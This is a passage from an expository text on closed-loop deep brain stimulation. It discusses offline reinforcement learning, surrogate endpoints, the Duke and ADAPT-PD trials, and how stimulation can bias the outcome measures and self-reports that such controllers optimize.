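Distance penalties still allow the controller to collect new data as it learns. Offline learning uses only recorded data, which avoids experimenting on the patient. The algorithm estimates a *Q*-value for each setting in each state, which is the expected total future reward after choosing that setting. However, the estimates are guesses for settings that clinicians never tried, and an algorithm that picks the setting with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

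Conservative Q-learning takes in recorded states, settings and rewards, and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) − average *Q* of the recorded settings

Suppose clinicians always used 2.0 mA in some state, where that setting has a value of 1.0, and the network guesses a value of 2.0 for 4.0 mA. If these are the only two settings, the penalty is 1.31. Lowering the guess to 0 reduces the penalty to 0.31, so training pushes the guess down and the controller stays at 2.0 mA. *Towards AI-controlled FES-restoration of movements* (2023) applies this method to cycling with functional electrical stimulation, which makes a person's leg muscles contract in a pattern that turns the pedals. The data came from a stimulation pattern the researchers had derived from a model.

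Pessimism lowers the estimated value of settings with little data, but it does not correct for misleading data. If a drifting beta peak gave one pulse width thousands of misleadingly good scores, conservative Q-learning would leave that pulse width's estimated value high. A controller trained this way can exploit errors in the proxy while staying within the range that clinicians used.

The method also can't find improvements outside the recorded range. Clinicians can widen the range by recording some sessions with varied settings, and Gao and colleagues suggest starting with random amplitudes within limits. Those sessions expose the patient to settings not chosen for their benefit. The bandit algorithm from Gupta and colleagues uses no prior training, so it has no recorded data on which to base conservative updates.

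In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a simpler form of pessimism to adaptive DBS. Their data contain the patient's neural signals every second but a score for slowness of movement only every 120 seconds. They train a model to predict the missing scores, subtract an allowance for uncertainty, and use the result as the reward. For example, if the model predicts a reward of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 for a common setting, and 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3 for a rare one, the one-sided 95% lower bounds are 0.72 and 0.41, so the algorithm ranks the common setting higher.

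The paper proves that the method works if the scored data cover what the best policy would do, and the scored and unscored data together cover what any policy would do. It reports that the learned policy achieved a higher cumulative reward for patients when applied to deep brain stimulation.

This reward comes from a symptom, so it is closer than beta power to what patients need. But with only one score every 120 seconds, the model has to predict 119 of every 120 rewards from the neural state and the stimulation. If stimulation changes the usual relationship between the neural signal and slowness, those predictions can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low, and allowing for statistical uncertainty would not correct them.

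### Adopting a policy only when the evidence supports it

Safe policy improvement tests a candidate policy before deployment, using recorded sessions, the baseline's average score and an acceptable risk of error. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60 and the candidate has an estimated score of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.08. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.57, which is below the baseline's score, so the clinic keeps the baseline. If more data reduced the standard error to 0.05, the lower bound would rise to 0.62 and the clinic could adopt the candidate.

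Estimating the score of a policy that has never run is difficult. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded session by how much more likely the candidate was than the recorded policy to choose the same settings. The weight is the product of the ratios for each choice, so small differences compound. If the candidate was 10% more likely to make each of 100 choices, the session gets a weight of almost 14,000, and a few such sessions can dominate the estimate. Long sessions therefore produce wide bounds, and the clinic will rarely adopt a candidate unless it is very close to the baseline.

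Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If 20 candidates are no better than the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A clinic can correct for this by requiring a stricter bound for each candidate, but that takes more data. In the Duke trial, Gao and colleagues simply deployed the candidate with the highest estimate. This saves clinic time but is not safe policy improvement, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

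The test can score a policy on a different measure from the one used to train it. If both use beta power, a policy that improves beta power without helping the patient will pass easily, and more data will only increase confidence in approving it. A clinic could instead train on beta power and approve the policy only if a lower bound on the patient's own rating is high enough.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao et al., 2023) presents a way to estimate end-of-session ratings for policies that patients have not tried. A neural network divides each recorded rating among the session's time steps, giving similar amounts to similar situations. Standard methods can then estimate the rating of a new policy. In tests that included neurostimulation for Parkinson's disease, the estimates were more accurate than those from existing methods alone. A clinic would still need a confidence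 bound around each estimate and recorded ratings that reflect how the patients were actually doing.

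## Clinical outcomes as objectives separate from the sensed signal

If a controller's score comes from the patient's condition, lowering beta power raises the score only if the patient also improves. But outcome measures are slow. A controller that adjusts the current every two seconds needs new information just as often, and patients can't rate their own stiffness that frequently. Designers can work around this by running two loops at different speeds.

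### Two loops at different speeds

The fast loop is an ordinary neural controller. It reads the sensed signal *s* and sets the stimulation *a* with a rule that has adjustable parameters *θ*, such as a pair of thresholds or the weights of a neural network:

*a* = *π*(*s*; *θ*)

The slow loop measures how the patient did over a whole session, day or month, and then keeps or changes *θ*. If the fast loop acts every two seconds, a 15-minute session contains 450 control steps and ends with one rating.

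The fast loop can follow a dose of medication as it wears off, and the slow loop can detect symptoms that beta power does not reflect. Clinical adaptive stimulation already works this way, with a clinician as the slow loop. Koeglsperger and colleagues write that thresholds need to be reassessed periodically, using the patient's response as well as recordings.

The slow loop can use an outcome as an objective, a constraint or a held-out check. If the outcome is the objective, the loop picks the parameters that give the best outcome, as smartwatch-guided DBS did with tremor. If it is a constraint, the loop rejects parameters whose outcome falls below a minimum and optimizes something else among the rest. If it is a held-out check, the loop doesn't use it to choose parameters, and someone looks at it afterwards to see whether the patient is better off.

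An objective steers the controller towards helping the patient, but the search also exploits any errors in the measurement. A held-out check does not improve the controller, but it can provide an unbiased test of whether the controller works. Once someone uses its results to choose the next controller, the check becomes an objective and is no longer unbiased.

The slow loop is also limited to the candidates it receives. If training has rewarded all of them for low beta power and they all do little to reduce tremor, the slow loop can only pick the one that reduces it most.

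### Why correlation is not enough

Medical statisticians call a proxy for a clinical outcome a surrogate endpoint, and a well-known one that failed was the suppression of extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, randomizing only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. In the 1991 report on the drugs encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

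Extra beats were correlated with sudden death, but they were partly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the extra beats without repairing the damage, and they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter test in 1989. A signal *B* is a valid surrogate for an outcome *Y* if a test of whether the treatment affects *B* is also a valid test of whether it affects *Y*. In practice, the signal has to predict the outcome, and knowing the treatment must add nothing once the signal is known:

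P(*Y* | *B*, *θ*) = P(*Y* | *B*)

Beta power can fail this test, as the earlier model of the reading suggests. At one setting, the disease process might contribute 50 units to the reading, with no other contribution. At another, it might contribute 80 units while stimulation suppresses 30 units of the rhythm near the electrode. Both readings are 50, but the patient at the second setting is worse off. Beta power also fails the test if stimulation impairs speech without changing beta power, because the setting then provides information about the patient that the reading does not.

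A correlation recorded at fixed settings cannot test the criterion, and a signal that meets it for one treatment may not meet it for another. For example, beta power could be a valid surrogate for the effect of medication but a poor one for the effect of a new pulse width. This is a serious limitation for a learning controller, because every new policy is in effect a new treatment. Better evidence would come from comparing many policies to see whether those that improve the signal more also improve the outcome more.

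### The Duke trial

The trial that Gao and colleagues ran at Duke University used a two-speed design in four patients. A tablet computer received the field potential from the implant, calculated beta power and sent back a new amplitude every two seconds. The policy took in the last ten beta readings and chose an amplitude between zero and the patient's usual level. During training, the reward at each step was:

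*r* = −0.3*a* if *B* is below *τ*

*r* = −1 − 0.3*a* otherwise

Here *a* is the amplitude as a fraction of the usual level, and *τ* is the beta threshold. Full stimulation that always keeps beta power below the threshold earns −0.3 per step. Switching the current off earns −0.25 per step if beta power then exceeds the threshold a quarter of the time, so the reward would favour no stimulation. The reward does not increase when beta power falls far below the threshold, and the main danger is undertreatment. Three of the four patients had marked tremor, and in two of them it returned within seconds when the current was low.

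Gao and colleagues left the three end-of-session scores out of this reward because one score per 5-to-20-minute session is too sparse to guide hundreds of decisions. The scores were the patient's rating, the share of the session with at least mild tremor, and grasp speed, which a sensor measured while the patient opened and closed one hand as fast as possible for ten seconds.

The protocol did use the scores in its next stage, to choose policies for the following visit. The team's evaluation model simulated a session under each policy and predicted a total that combined the training reward with grasp speed, the rating and tremor. In a test on six policies per patient, the model generally ranked the policies more accurately than two standard methods did.

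Even at this stage, the choice depended on beta power as well as outcomes, and a policy could rank well largely because of its beta readings. For three of the patients, raising the rating from 1 to 10 would add 90 points to the total. Keeping beta power below the threshold for a whole 15-minute session, instead of above it throughout, would add 450 points without discounting, or about 99 if each step's reward counted 1% less than the one before.

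| Measure | In the training reward | In the score for choosing policies | Result compared with constant stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation energy | Yes, through amplitude | Yes, through amplitude | 20–55% lower |
| Beta power | Yes | Yes | Mostly no significant difference |
| Grasp speed | No | Yes | Mostly no significant difference |
| Tremor | No | Yes | Mostly no significant difference |
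| Patient's rating | No | Yes | Mostly no significant difference |

The team tested the learned policies, and smaller networks trained to imitate them, for about 15 hours in total. The energy saving was statistically significant in all four patients. Gao and colleagues also conclude that the controllers were "non-inferior" to constant stimulation, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

The team used rank-sum tests, which check whether the data would be surprising if both treatments worked equally well. A nonsignificant result can mean that the treatments are equal or that there were too few sessions to detect a difference. For example, if patients rated a learned controller 0.8 points lower on average, with a standard error of 0.5, the difference would not be significant (*p* = 0.11), but the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.8 points worse to 0.2 points better.

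To show non-inferiority, researchers decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. With a margin of one point, the controller in the example would fail. Gao and colleagues set no margin. One patient had 84 minutes of constant stimulation, or between 5 and 16 sessions. With ten sessions of each treatment, a rank-sum test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations.

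Most of the tests detected a difference between constant stimulation and the few sessions with stimulation switched off, so they could reveal a complete loss of benefit. A partial loss could still have gone unnoticed.

Between visits, the team either fine-tuned the best-performing policies or trained new ones. The top policy's score tends to be too high, as with offline estimates. If six policies are equally good and each average rating has a standard error of 0.5, the highest rating will be about 0.6 points too high on average.

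Testing the winner again in new sessions removes this kind of luck, but not errors that recur across sessions. For example, a policy might raise the current whenever the patient moves a hand. Each round of selection would favour it because it would do well in every ten-second grasp test, even if it undertreated the patient for the rest of the session. By the end of the trial, grasp speed, tremor and the rating had all been used both to select the controllers and to evaluate them. A measure that had no part in the selection, such as walking speed, would have been a better check.

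In their follow-up on human feedback, Gao and colleagues compared the training reward with patients' outcomes across six policies for each of four patients, probably the same four as in the earlier study. They tested each policy for more than 100 minutes. The rating made up half of the outcome score, and grasp speed and tremor made up a quarter each. The rank correlations between reward and outcome were −0.6, −0.2, 0.09 and 0.09, whereas a good surrogate would have shown a clearly positive correlation.

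These numbers suggest that choosing a policy by its reward would have been little better than choosing at random. But with only six policies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Clinicians had also screened out potentially harmful policies, and the remaining ones had similar outcomes, which made any relationship harder to detect. And some policies may have earned higher rewards by saving energy, which a patient would not feel.

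The ordinary linear correlations were negative in all four patients, from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the reward consisting only of penalties while the outcome scores are positive. But adding a constant to every reward would make them all positive without changing the correlation, so the sign of the rewards cannot be the reason. The negative correlations may be noise, but they are worth a larger test.

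### A patient diary as the check in ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD was much larger than the Duke trial and took place in patients' homes. But its controller followed a fixed rule, so the trial tested whether a beta-driven device could maintain the benefits of treatment, not what a learning algorithm would do with more freedom.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the trial's primary publication, describes 68 patients in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes spent 30 days on each in random order, without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one mode used that one. Medication stayed the same throughout. Patients could then continue with their chosen mode for another ten months.

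The main outcome came from a diary in which patients recorded their "on" time, when symptoms are well controlled, without troublesome dyskinesia. The device had no access to the diary, so it could not adjust stimulation to improve the entries. A patient met the goal if adaptive stimulation did not reduce this time by more than a set limit compared with constant stimulation. The original limit was one standard deviation, and the researchers later added a limit of two hours a day. The trial would succeed if at least half of the patients met the goal. With the later limit, 91% met it in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode.

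A patient can meet this goal without improving, since a drop in good time from ten hours a day to eight and a quarter would count as a success. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that good time increased for 22 patients and decreased for 13 in dual-threshold mode, while in single-threshold mode it increased for 13 and decreased for 16. Good time rose by an average of about 1.4 hours a day in dual-threshold mode, but the change varied widely between patients.

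Koeglsperger and colleagues also point out that patients knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations could have influenced the diaries. The analysis left out about a third of enrolled patients because they did not tolerate adaptive stimulation or had an inadequate signal, so the results apply to patients in whom beta-driven control already looked workable.

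The energy saving was smaller than at Duke. The primary publication reports 15% for single-threshold mode, while Koeglsperger and colleagues give 13% for that mode and 11% for the other mode. They suspect that earlier studies found savings of around 40% because they tested few patients for short periods in a laboratory. The Duke sessions were also short and took place in a clinic.

About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time on it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier days or fewer side effects at particular times, which the diary does not capture. A slow loop that maximized good time would have chosen differently for these patients than one that followed their preferences. Stimulation might also change patients' preferences, which would make them a less independent measure.

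The eight patients in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* answered short questionnaires repeatedly at home during two weeks of constant and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Their overall well-being improved significantly on adaptive stimulation (*p* = 0.007), but the improvement in movement was not quite significant (*p* = 0.058). The patients knew which treatment they were receiving. The study shows that researchers can collect outcomes far more often than once a month, which would give a slow loop more data.

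Held-out checks can also detect harms that the main outcome misses. The US National Institutes of Health summary *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports that, in the blinded trial of stimulation controlled by gamma activity, the personalized programs did not increase depression or anxiety or disturb sleep. These checks matter most for a controller that optimizes movement, because it could worsen sleep to make movement slightly faster.

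### How an optimizer could game a behavioural score

Replacing a neural score with a behavioural one does not rule out gaming. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues used reaction time as a measure of cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response in favour of one that suits the current goal. Their rats chose between two ports. The lit port was correct under one rule, and the port on a fixed side was correct under the other. The rule changed without warning after five correct choices in a row. Reaction time should fall if a rat's control improves, but also if the rat becomes less careful.

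The drift-diffusion model separates the two explanations. It treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. The distance between the boundaries, *c*, represents caution, and the average rate of accumulation, *v*, represents how well the animal processes the evidence. In the simplest version, with no initial bias and a noise variance of 1:

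accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−*cv*))

average decision time = (*c*/2*v*) tanh(*cv*/2)

The table applies these formulas to four illustrative animals.

| Caution *c* | Processing *v* | Accuracy | Decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 94% | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 88% | 0.43 |

The second animal differs from the first only in being less cautious, and the third differs from the first only in processing evidence better. An optimizer scored on reaction time would select the second, although its accuracy is 12 percentage points lower than the third's. Checking accuracy would expose the problem. The fourth animal is harder to judge because its better processing offsets its loss of caution, leaving its accuracy the same as the first animal's.

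The real rats resembled the fourth animal. In a first group of 15 rats given preset stimulation, reaction time fell by about 60 milliseconds, with no significant change in accuracy. In the fitted model, caution fell and processing improved. The rats therefore seem to have responded faster partly because their control improved and partly because they were willing to decide on less evidence.

In a second group, a Bayesian optimizer chose the amplitude after every trial to minimize reaction time, for 775 trials per rat. It found an effective amplitude in all six rats, and these settings shortened reaction times by just over 50 milliseconds in follow-up sessions. The improvement was about as large as with the standard setting, which the researchers had found through months of manual testing. Accuracy again did not change significantly, but a small loss would be hard to detect with six rats.

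On alternate days, the team had also tested amplitudes spread evenly over the whole range. In most rats, the amplitude with the fastest reactions slightly reduced accuracy and made the animal slower to start each trial. A somewhat lower amplitude made reactions slightly slower but improved both other measures. An optimizer that minimizes only reaction time will miss this better compromise. This is a mild form of gaming, and the researchers could see it only because they measured outcomes that the optimizer did not use. They suggest optimizing several outcomes together or giving clinicians a range of settings to choose from.

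### The case for neural objectives

Outcomes are even harder to measure for psychiatric conditions. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) considers stimulation of the ventral capsule and striatum, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that researchers are also testing for depression. Tremor responds to a new setting within seconds, but mood and compulsions can take days or weeks, and patients' reports of them also depend on events in their lives. Nagrale and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made many patients' symptoms much worse. At two weeks per setting, comparing eight contacts would take almost four months, and a bad week at work could change which contact appears to work best.

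They propose using a behavioural measure, reaction time on a task with distracting information, to infer whether stimulation has engaged the intended brain circuit. In earlier studies, stimulation changed these times by 5–10% within a few seconds, and participants whose cognitive control improved also reported less depression and anxiety. In a simulation based on data from six people with epilepsy, the most successful algorithm found the best electrode contact about 80% of the time when its answer was chosen by a vote across several runs. Testing would take a few hours.

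The same reasoning applies more strongly to a neural measure, which a device could record at home without asking the patient to do anything. Physiological effects also tend to take fewer measurements to detect than effects on reaction time.

Whether that advantage outweighs a neural measure's bias depends on how many outcome measurements are available. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.5. A neural estimate with almost no noise but a bias of 0.5 points would be more accurate than an average of fewer than 16 ratings, but less accurate than an average of more. This comparison favors the neural measure because it ignores how searching over many settings would magnify the bias.

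Neural measures also depend on the self-reports they would replace. Nagrale and colleagues explain that reliable neural markers for psychiatric conditions have been hard to find partly because candidate markers have to predict these reports, which are noisy. They add that choosing contacts by brain imaging, another way to target a circuit, has not fully predicted who improves. Reaching the right circuit may be necessary for benefit but not sufficient.

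Fast measures may be most useful for narrowing the search. A clinician could use a circuit measure to reduce eight contacts to three in an afternoon, then test each of the three for two weeks and compare symptoms. That would take six weeks instead of sixteen, and the clinician would still base the final choice on the patient's condition.

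## When stimulation changes the person who reports the outcome

A clinician who wants to know how a patient is doing usually has to ask, and the answer comes from the brain that the device is stimulating. Stimulation can raise a rating by relieving symptoms. It can also act on mood, attention, memory or standards of judgement, and raise the rating while the symptoms stay the same. If *R*(*θ*) is the patient's report at settings *θ* and *Y*(*θ*) is the patient's true condition, then:

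*R*(*θ*) = *Y*(*θ*) + *b*(*θ*)

Here *b* is the reporting error. The error from a patient's natural cheerfulness is the same at every stimulation setting, so it cancels when settings are compared, but bias caused by the stimulation changes with the setting and remains in the comparison. A patient's report is therefore an independent outcome measure only if *b* is the same at every setting, or if someone has measured how it varies.

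A controller that keeps the setting with the highest report selects for benefit and bias together. If the two vary independently between settings and follow normal distributions, the average share of the winner's apparent advantage that comes from bias is:

*V*(*b*) / (*V*(*Y*) + *V*(*b*))

*V* is the variance between settings. If the standard deviation is 1 point for true benefit and 0.5 points for bias, bias accounts for a fifth of the advantage. Clinicians normally remove poor settings before a search begins, which leaves candidates of similar quality. If that cuts the standard deviation of true benefit to 0.5 points, bias accounts for half the advantage.

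### Changes in mood, awareness and standards

The part of the subthalamic nucleus that controls movement lies within millimetres of a part involved in emotion. The systematic review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* links mania and hypomania, its milder form, mainly to electrodes in the lower inner part of the nucleus and to the frequency of stimulation. Patients felt euphoric and grandiose, and some gambled or drove dangerously. Clinicians can reverse these effects by lowering the amplitude or frequency, or by moving to a higher contact. An optimizer adjusts these same settings, so it could lift a patient's mood at some of the settings it tries and not at others.

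Stimulation can change a patient's mood abruptly. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 52-year-old man who felt "giddiness and euphoria" at about 3.0 volts on one contact, and more strongly as the voltage rose to 3.5. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* covers 22 patients whose mood rose during their first programming after surgery. The study selected patients who had this reaction, so it does not estimate how common it is.

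Doctors treat some psychiatric conditions by stimulating the ventral capsule and the nearby nucleus accumbens, but this can also cause hypomania. The review *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* reports that these episodes are usually transient and that changing the settings reverses some of them. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that a smile or a burst of mirth might help clinicians identify the best contact, though nobody yet knows whether such reactions predict benefit. An optimizer that chose settings by how much the patient smiled would maximize immediate mood, whether or not the compulsions improved.

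Stimulation can make people more cautious or depressed, as well as elated or reckless. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, brief stimulation reduced risk-taking in a card game by an average of 0.72 standard deviations across 15 patients. Neurologists have also described a woman who became acutely depressed when they stimulated 2 mm below the site that relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. If caution or low mood biased a patient's reports, a controller could reject a setting that was good for movement.

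None of this measures how much a euphoric patient would overrate their own walking. Asking the patient whether stimulation has affected a rating may not help either. Meier and D'Sa (2025) point out in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that people often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one coherent account.

Stimulation can also remove a patient's awareness that anything is wrong. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after surgery for Parkinson's disease. He ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. His insight returned when his doctors adjusted the stimulation. A controller that relied on his reports would have detected little of the harm until it changed the settings.

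Poor awareness of symptoms biases a comparison between settings even if stimulation doesn't cause the poor awareness. Many people with Parkinson's disease notice their dyskinesia less than observers do. If a patient never notices it, their ratings will be too favorable at both settings, and more so at the setting that causes more dyskinesia.

A response shift is a change in the standards a person uses to rate their condition. Suppose a patient rates their mobility 4 out of 10 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but now rates their earlier mobility as 2. By the patient's new standards, the gain is 4 points rather than 2. But the retrospective rating depends on memory and current mood, and stimulation might affect both.

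A response shift can follow from a real improvement, as when a patient who can walk again begins to expect more, so finding one does not show that stimulation acted on judgement. Seymour, Barbe and colleagues (2016) provide more direct evidence that stimulation can affect judgement in *Deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus modulates sensitivity to decision outcome*. They tested 22 patients with stimulation on and off, and found that it changed how sensitive the patients' choices were to the value of an outcome. The task was a learning game, so it is uncertain whether symptom ratings would change in the same way.

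### Expectation can change the symptom itself

Mercado, Constantoyannis and colleagues (2006), in *Expectation and the Placebo Effect in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, separated the effect of stimulation from the effect of knowing whether it was on. Ten patients went 12 hours without medication or stimulation. An examiner who did not know whether the stimulator was on then scored their movement in four conditions, in random order. In two conditions the patients knew its state. In the other two, a researcher switched it on briefly and then pressed on or off at random, so that a sensation at the start would not reveal which had been chosen.

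The table shows the average motor scores. Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

| | Patient knew | Patient did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation off | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| Stimulation on | 30.6 | 34.5 |
| Improvement | 20.1 | 13.1 |

Knowledge increased the apparent benefit by 7.0 points, about a third of the total. The evidence is thin because the study had only ten patients and the interaction barely reached significance (*p* = 0.049). The effect was clearest for slowness (*p* = 0.059) and weaker for rigidity (*p* = 0.10) and tremor (*p* = 0.23).

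The examiner was blinded, so altered self-report can't explain these scores. The patients appear to have moved better when they knew they were receiving treatment and worse when they knew they were not. In the earlier equation, expectation changed *Y*, at least for the 15 minutes before the examination.

This still creates a problem for an optimizer, because patients can feel some settings. Suppose one setting lowers the score by 13.1 points without the patient noticing. Another lowers it by only 10 but causes tingling, which makes the patient certain that the device is on. If that certainty lowers the score by another 3.9 points, as in the table, the total is 13.9 and the optimizer selects the weaker setting. The patient is left with a smaller improvement if the effect of expectation fades once the tingling is familiar.

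### Patients who wanted more stimulation

*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, discusses a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes how Synofzik adjusted the device after a battery change. At each voltage the patient rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

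| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The two men settled on 3 volts. The next day the patient felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, so he asked for a higher voltage, which Synofzik refused.

An optimizer would have chosen 4 volts, and a constraint on anxiety would not have stopped it, because the patient reported none at that voltage. His rating may have been accurate, since he was the best judge of whether he felt happy. The disagreement was over whether a feeling in the clinic was the right thing to maximize. A few minutes at 4 volts can't show how someone would work, sleep or treat other people after a month at that setting.

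Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not raise stimulation above an established therapeutic level at a patient's request, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that everyone is an expert on their own disposition, whereas few people understand heart rhythms. A lack of evidence weakens both positions, because the patient in this case soon stopped attending check-ups and his doctors could not follow how he fared.

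An earlier case involved much greater harm. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman who controlled the stimulation from an electrode placed in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. A passage from the report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), describes her stimulating herself all day at the worst times and neglecting her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the amplitude dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established a potential for addiction to DBS.

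A controller that treated her choices as evidence of benefit would have learned to give the maximum current. Yet at times she begged for her access to be limited, then soon demanded the stimulator back. Because her choices conflicted, the controller's estimate of benefit would have depended on when it recorded them.

Frequent use does not even show that a patient enjoys the stimulation. *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man*, a 1963 report on two patients, found that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Morgan, diDonato and colleagues later reported in *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* that such behaviour is not confined to the thalamus or to pain patients.

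Doctors published these single cases because they were unusual, so we can't estimate from them how often patients want harmful settings. But they show that patients can be satisfied with stimulation that doesn't benefit them. Ethicists have discussed a milder example, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with stimulation that had not reduced her symptoms.

### Which measures the changes can reach

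Stimulation can affect a measurement through the patient's judgement, expectations, or effort and impulsivity. The table shows how much each of these affects the outcome measures a controller might use.

| Measure | Patient's judgement | Expectation | Effort and impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Directly | Directly | Slightly |
| Diary | Directly | Directly | Through missed or careless entries |
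| Relative's report | Through what the patient says | If either person knows the setting | Through behaviour at home |
| Blinded clinician | Strongly in interviews, little in movement tests | Through the patient's performance | Through the patient's performance |
| Timed task | Little | Through performance | Strongly |
| Accelerometer | Little | Through activity | Through activity |
| Medical events | Through whether the patient seeks help | Slightly | Through risk-taking |

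A diary covers many hours, so one euphoric moment affects it less than it would a single self-rating, but a bias that lasts as long as the stimulation affects every entry. Factual questions should leave less room for bias than general ones. For example, "Did you need help getting out of a chair today?" requires less judgement than "How well did you move today?"

**A relative's report.** Relatives can notice what the patient overlooks. In the compulsive self-stimulation case, the woman's family pressed her to seek help. But a family can mistake early hypomania for recovery, especially if the patient has more energy and does more around the house. Relatives may also prefer a setting that makes the patient easier to live with, which is not always the one the patient would choose.

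Blinding the clinician removes bias from the clinician's expectations but not from the patient's. It also provides less protection when the examination is an interview. A clinician can test rigidity by moving the patient's arm but has to ask the patient about guilt, and stimulation may already have changed the answer.

A timed task doesn't depend on the patient's opinion of the outcome, but stimulation can still affect the result by making the patient more motivated or less careful. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients responded to one signal and held back for another. With stimulation on, they reacted faster but more often responded when they should have held back. The paper links both effects to the same loop between the subthalamic nucleus and the supplementary motor cortex, so a controller might be unable to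 increase speed without also increasing errors.

Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, found that patients receiving stimulation responded impulsively when they were under pressure to be fast. Most timed tests apply that pressure. The researchers describe the subthalamic nucleus as raising the amount of evidence a person needs before responding. This amount corresponds to caution in the drift-diffusion model of the rats' reaction times, and the same check on accuracy would reveal much of the effect.

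Motivation is harder to separate from improved movement. Kojovic, Higgins and colleagues (2019) report in *Enhanced Motivational Modulation of Motor Behaviour with Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* that stimulation strengthens the influence of motivation on movement. A patient might therefore try harder during a ten-second grasp test but move no better at home. If the extra effort continued at home, it would be a benefit, particularly for someone whose illness had made them apathetic.

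A wrist accelerometer can record movement all day without special effort from the patient, so it can help show whether a good test result carries over into daily life. But it can't distinguish purposeful activity from restlessness, so a hypomanic patient who paces the house at night would have a high step count that could be mistaken for improvement.

Medical events such as falls, hospital admissions and heart problems depend little on how the patient feels about the treatment. The woman who stimulated herself compulsively had several episodes of an abnormal heart rhythm, which would have signaled to a controller that her choices were not safe. But such events are usually too rare to guide a controller's choice of settings, so they are more useful as alarms that stop it. For example, if a patient falls once a year at one setting and twice a year at another, it would take about 24 years at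 each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Combining measures helps only if their errors have different causes. A self-rating, a diary and an interview could all improve because of the same lift in mood. A self-rating, an error count and an all-day movement record are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Closed-loop stimulation for depression

In Parkinson's disease, a clinician can check a patient's claim to be less stiff. Depression has no comparable sign, and the illness distorts judgement. Guilt and hopelessness are partly beliefs about oneself and the future. If stimulation makes a patient stop believing that her life is worthless, her rating improves because her judgement has changed, and that change is part of the recovery. An outcome measure that subtracted every effect of stimulation on judgement would therefore leave out some of the benefit.

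Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman who had been depressed since childhood and had not responded to medication or electroconvulsive therapy. They first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days, during which she rated her symptoms 335 times. They used these ratings to define periods of high and low severity, and found that high-frequency (gamma) activity in the amygdala distinguished the two with 77% accuracy.

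They then implanted two permanent leads, one in the amygdala to sense and one in the ventral capsule and striatum to stimulate. When gamma activity crossed a threshold, the device delivered six seconds of stimulation at 1 mA. The clinicians set the threshold and the response, so the device was not autonomous.

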